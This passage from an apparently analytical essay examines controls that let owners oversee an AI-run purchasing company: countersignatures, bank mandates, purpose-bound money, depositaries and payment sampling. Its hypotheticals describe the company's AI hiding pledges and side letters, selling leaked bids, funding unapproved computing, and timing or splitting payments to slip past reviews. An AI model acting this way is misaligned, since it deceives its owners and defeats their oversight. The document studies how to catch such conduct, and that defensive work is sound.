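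If the purchasing company had pledged its bonds to a lender with this duty, its owners' custodian would have known within a day or so. A different lender would have no such duty, and a company's promise to tell its custodian about every pledge doesn't by itself cancel a secret pledge.

### Reading the payments that come later

The most direct way to find a hidden debt is still to write to the suppliers and lenders. If they lie or don't answer, the owners can wait for a payment to reveal the debt.

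Reading the bank's record until June would catch the $3 million due in March under the side letter, but it would mean waiting half a year to determine what the company owed in December. An AI system that knew the review ended in June could also promise to pay in July. Owners who keep reading the record indefinitely avoid this problem, but they still learn about each debt only when the company pays it.

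### When does a limit on authority bind an outsider?

A rule could instead make the side letter unenforceable. Contracts above a certain size would bind the organization only if an outsider countersigned them.

New York State has such a rule: most state agencies' contracts for more than $50,000 need the state comptroller's approval before they take effect, according to Justia's *Accounting Systems; Approval of Contracts* (2025). The threshold is $25,000 if the state agrees to give something other than money. This lower threshold is useful because it covers deals in which organizations swap favors without a bank payment. Agencies must also notify the comptroller immediately of any liability they incur.

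A supplier can't avoid the rule by saying it didn't know about it. In *Charlie's at the Fair, LLC v State of New York*, an appeals court dismissed several claims against the state because a contract like this is unenforceable until the comptroller approves it. The court said that anyone who contracts with the state is "chargeable with knowledge" of the laws that limit the state's power to contract. The Commercial Division Blog describes a 2020 ruling that applied the same principle to a city. A supplier with an invalid city contract can't recover the value of the work it did.

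Company law usually puts this risk on the company instead. Under the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006*, limits in a company's constitution on what its directors can agree to don't affect an outsider who deals with the company in good faith. The outsider doesn't have to ask about limits, and knowing that the directors have exceeded their powers doesn't by itself show bad faith. Shareholders can ask a court to stop the directors from exceeding their powers, but not once the company is legally committed.

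This makes sense because a pump supplier can't study every customer's constitution. The Act's explanatory notes say that an outsider acting in good faith need not worry about a customer's constitution. But owners who write "no contract above $100,000 without a countersignature" into their company's constitution may get very little protection from it.

The answer varies with the kind of organization and the law it falls under:

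| Rule | Does the limit bind a supplier who didn't know of it? | Does it bind one who did? |
|---|---|---|
| New York state contracts | Yes | Yes |
| UK companies | No | Not on the strength of that knowledge alone |
| UK charities | No, if the supplier gave full value or didn't know it was dealing with a charity | Yes, if it knew it was dealing with a charity |
| EU companies | Generally no | Generally no, even if the company published the limit |

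An EU exception could help owners. *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* (2017) allows a country to let companies enforce a published rule that several people must sign together. The owners could make an outsider one of the required signers. However, the rule has to concern the general power to represent the company, so they probably couldn't limit it to large contracts. The outsider would also have to sign small contracts or delegate signing them.

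AI systems have changed little about this so far. A model law from UNCITRAL (2024), the UN trade law body, attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses it, even if the result was unexpected. One optional article would make an exception if the user couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known this. A supplier that agreed to keep a $3 million promise out of the contract might have trouble explaining why it thought the owners expected that promise.

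Owners can improve their position by telling suppliers about the limit. Thomsons' *Agency Reimagined*, an Australian law firm's article on AI agents, explains that internal limits on an agent's authority don't matter under Australian law unless somebody tells the outsider about them. The contract is the safest place to state the limit. In *Matter of Worth Constr. Co., Inc. v Hevesi*, a builder's contract with New York's Thruway Authority made the comptroller's approval an express condition. The court treated the lack of approval as a complete bar to the builder's claim, provided the comptroller could lawfully do the review.

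*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft wording for companies whose AI systems deal with each other. The two companies agree in advance what each system may do, and under one option neither is bound by an action outside those limits. Under another option, a company is bound by such an action unless it objects promptly. That would be a poor choice for the purchasing company's owners, because they can't object to a letter they haven't seen. Under either option, the terms bind only the companies that sign them.

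### What a countersignature doesn't stop

The company can still keep a promise that no court would enforce. Its AI system might send the $3 million in March to secure the supplier's help next year. The owners therefore need a matching instruction at the bank that blocks any payment above the threshold unless the countersigner approves it. Banks normally have to follow valid instructions, but they can agree to this restriction.

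An organization could also stay under a threshold by splitting a large contract into smaller ones. Sixty contracts for $50,000 each would add up to $3 million without any exceeding New York's limit, so the rule should count everything promised to one supplier over the year. Some debts don't come from contracts, such as the damages that suppliers might claim over the leaked bids in history D.

The main drawback is delay. In 2023 New York's comptroller reviewed 26,128 contracts worth $163 billion and took an average of about six days each, according to the comptroller's own account, published by NAST (2024), an association of state treasurers. New York Focus' *Budget Allows Hochul to Spend $1.5 Billion Without Normal Review* (2026) gives an average of about eight days for 2025, with nearly 90% of contracts reviewed within 15 days.

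Six days is a short wait for a highway project but a long one for an AI system that can agree on a price in minutes. There will be pressure to make exceptions, as there was in New York, where the 2026 budget exempted $1.5 billion from the normal review. New York Focus found that money exempted in this way had sometimes gone unspent for long periods, which suggests that speed wasn't always necessary.

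For some public authorities, New York limits the delay by making a contract valid if the comptroller hasn't acted within 90 days, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 2879-A*. This protects suppliers from a slow reviewer, but it would be dangerous to apply the same rule to an AI-run organization, which could submit ten times as many contracts as the reviewer can read and wait for most of them to take effect.

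### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

A countersigner sees what the company agreed to buy. Before paying, accountants compare the order, the invoice, and a record of what arrived to check that the company received what it is being billed for. If the company orders 1,000 valves at $40 each, receives 900, and is billed for 1,000, the comparison shows that it should pay $36,000 rather than $40,000.

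This works because three different people usually write the three documents. In an AI-run company, one system might place the order, record the delivery and approve the invoice, so a perfect match would prove little. An independent warehouse that counts the goods and sends its record directly to whoever does the matching would restore most of the match's value as evidence.

Even an honest match does not show whether the company needed the valves or whether $40 was a fair price. The pumps in history C would pass, since the order and the invoice are both for $6 million, and the computing in history D would pass too.

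### Permission that comes with the payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, checks a purchase against the buyer's wishes before any money moves. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes how an AI agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The agent drafts a "mandate", a statement of what it may buy and pay. PayPal gives a budget, a product category and a time window as examples of such limits.
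2. The user reads the mandate on a screen that no AI model controls, and signs it.
3. The agent finds something to buy, and the seller signs a description of the purchase.
4. The agent signs a second mandate for that exact purchase and sends it along with the first.
5. The seller checks the purchase against the user's limits, and the firm that provides the payment credentials checks the payment.
6. Both checks produce signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

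AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary software without a language model has to do the checking. This makes mandates much better evidence than a description the company writes on its own payment. If the owners signed a mandate for up to $20,000 of bearings by June 30, an agent that tried to spend $400,000 on computing would fail the check.

The protection depends on the limits. The agent drafts them, and an owner who signs a mandate for "up to $3 million of industrial goods" has given up most of the control. AP2 also allows one firm to play several or all of the roles, so principals would want the credentials to come from a firm that the AI-run company doesn't control. They would also have to close any other route by which the company could pay.

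A valid signature also doesn't show what the owners meant. *The Authority Problem*, an article from the law firm FBT Gibbons, warns that an authenticated transaction isn't necessarily an authorized one. For example, if the mandate allows "computing", a training run the owners never asked for would still fall within the mandate.

Another approach attaches the conditions to the money. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper* (2023) describes digital money inside a "wrapper", a piece of code that releases it only under certain conditions. In the paper's example, the code has a list of approved payees and an expiry date. The owners could put $100,000 for the company in a wrapper that pays only one computing supplier and expires in December. Any money left in January could go back to the owners.

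Once the supplier gets the money, it can spend it on anything. Singapore's central bank chose this deliberately, because money would be less useful if its conditions lasted forever. But this means a friendly supplier could send the money back to the company. Whoever writes the code also controls the list of payees, so the company's AI system must not write it.

### A custodian that also checks compliance

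The European depositary combines several of these checks with custody. Besides holding or recording the fund's assets, it must:

- know about every cash account that the fund has, and get information on accounts at other banks directly from those banks;
- reconcile the cash movements every day, or whenever they occur if they are rare;
- look each evening for large payments, especially any that don't fit the fund's business;
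- monitor whether the fund has kept to its own limits on investments and borrowing;
- report an irregularity to the fund's manager, and to the authorities if nobody can clear it up.

A depositary also has the right to see the manager's books and visit its offices. An ordinary custodian would probably have processed the computing payments in history D without comment, but a depositary would have had a duty to notice that a purchasing company was spending $2 million on training a model.

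Funds are unusually easy to check, though. A fund's documents might limit its investment in any one company to 10% of its money, and a depositary can check this with arithmetic. A bank can't tell from cash flows whether a purchasing company pays fair prices and treats its suppliers honestly, as its owners want. Even for funds, the depositary checks after the event and gets much of its information from the manager. For losses other than lost custody assets, it is liable only if it was negligent or intentionally failed in its duties, according to the law firm Linklaters.

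### How many payments to check

Somebody still has to look at individual payments, but a sample can be enough to find an improper one. Suppose the purchasing company makes 5,000 payments a year, 2% of them (100) are improper, and a reviewer picks 150 at random. Each payment picked has a 98% chance of being proper, so the chance that all 150 are proper is about 0.98^150, or 5%. The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one improper payment.

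If only one of the 5,000 payments is improper, a reviewer who checks 150 of them has a 150 / 5,000, or 3%, chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to check 4,750 payments.

Both figures assume that the reviewer recognizes an improper payment on sight. This is a strong assumption when the company's AI system writes the supporting documents:

| Improper payments among 5,000 | Reviewer recognizes all of them | Reviewer recognizes half | Reviewer recognizes one in ten |
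|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A reviewer who is easy to fool gains more from better documents, such as a usage log straight from the computing supplier, than from a bigger sample.

A clean sample can also miss many improper payments. If a sample of 150 payments contains nothing wrong, up to about 100 of the year's 5,000 payments could still be improper, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the company spends $30 million that year, its average payment is $6,000, and 100 average payments total $600,000.

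The five payments of $400,000 in history D are much larger than average. A random sample of 150 would have about a 14% chance of including any of them, but a reviewer who also looked at every payment above $100,000 would see all five. The reviewer should choose the random sample after the company has made the payments, so that the company's system can't tidy up the sampled files in advance.

At half an hour each, checking 150 payments takes 75 hours and checking all 5,000 takes 2,500. An AI reviewer could read every payment for far less, which may soon make small samples unnecessary. The AI would still need documents that the company's own system didn't write.

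### Telling the four histories apart

In history A, where all is in order, none of the additions turns up anything. They have different effects on the purchasing company's other three histories:

| Addition | B: pledged bonds | C: $3 million side letter | D: forbidden income and unwanted spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the bank about pledges and searching the register | Finds the pledge, unless it is private | No effect | No effect |
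| Asking suppliers about outside promises | No effect | Finds the promise, if the supplier is honest | Probably no effect |
| Reading later payments | Shows the bonds leaving if the creditor takes them | Shows $3 million in March with no invoice | No effect on last year's deals |
| Checking what lies behind large payments and deposits | No effect | No effect before March | Finds computing that nobody approved and "market research" sold to bidders |
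| Mandates or purpose-bound money | No effect on the pledge | Blocks the March payment, unless the limits allow it | Blocks the computing, unless the limits allow it, but not the sale of bids |
| Countersignature | Voids the pledge if the limit binds the creditor | Voids the promise if the limit binds the supplier | Brings large computing contracts to an outsider's attention |

For B, the easiest useful step is to ask the bank. C needs a letter to the supplier and a countersignature rule that the supplier has agreed to. D is the hardest because it involves both spending and forbidden income. Payment controls can stop the spending, but they don't catch the income, which arrives as a deposit, so somebody has to ask the payers what they got for their money. Even with these additions, B could still look like A if a private pledge was made carefully, as could C if the supplier was loyal.

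### The price of more control

These additions expose a lot of private business information. A bank that reads every order and invoice learns what the company pays each supplier, and it may also serve the company's competitors. AP2 reduces this problem by showing each checker only the limits it needs. Similarly, a bank could see that a countersigner approved a contract without seeing the contract.

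Speed is harder to deal with. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a serious problem for a person who reads payments afterwards, but less of one for a spending limit in the bank's software, which can stop the thousandth payment of the day as easily as the first. Automatic limits therefore suit routine purchases, and people should review the few commitments large enough to justify a week's wait.

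The more a custodian can check and refuse, the more it acts as a manager, which the principals then need to watch. A bank with a veto over contracts could steer them to its own clients, or stall until the company paid a higher fee. ESMA (2025), the EU's securities regulator, reviewed how EU countries supervise depositaries. It found an "acute concentration" of depositaries in many countries and warned that this could increase the risk to the whole system. If three banks held the assets of most AI-run organizations and approved their contracts, a fault at one bank could halt thousands of businesses at once.

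Principals can limit this power by dividing the work. The bank would hold the money and enforce the payment limits, a separate firm would countersign large contracts, and the principals would choose which payments to review. This costs more than giving everything to one bank, but no single outsider could both approve a bad contract and hide the payment.
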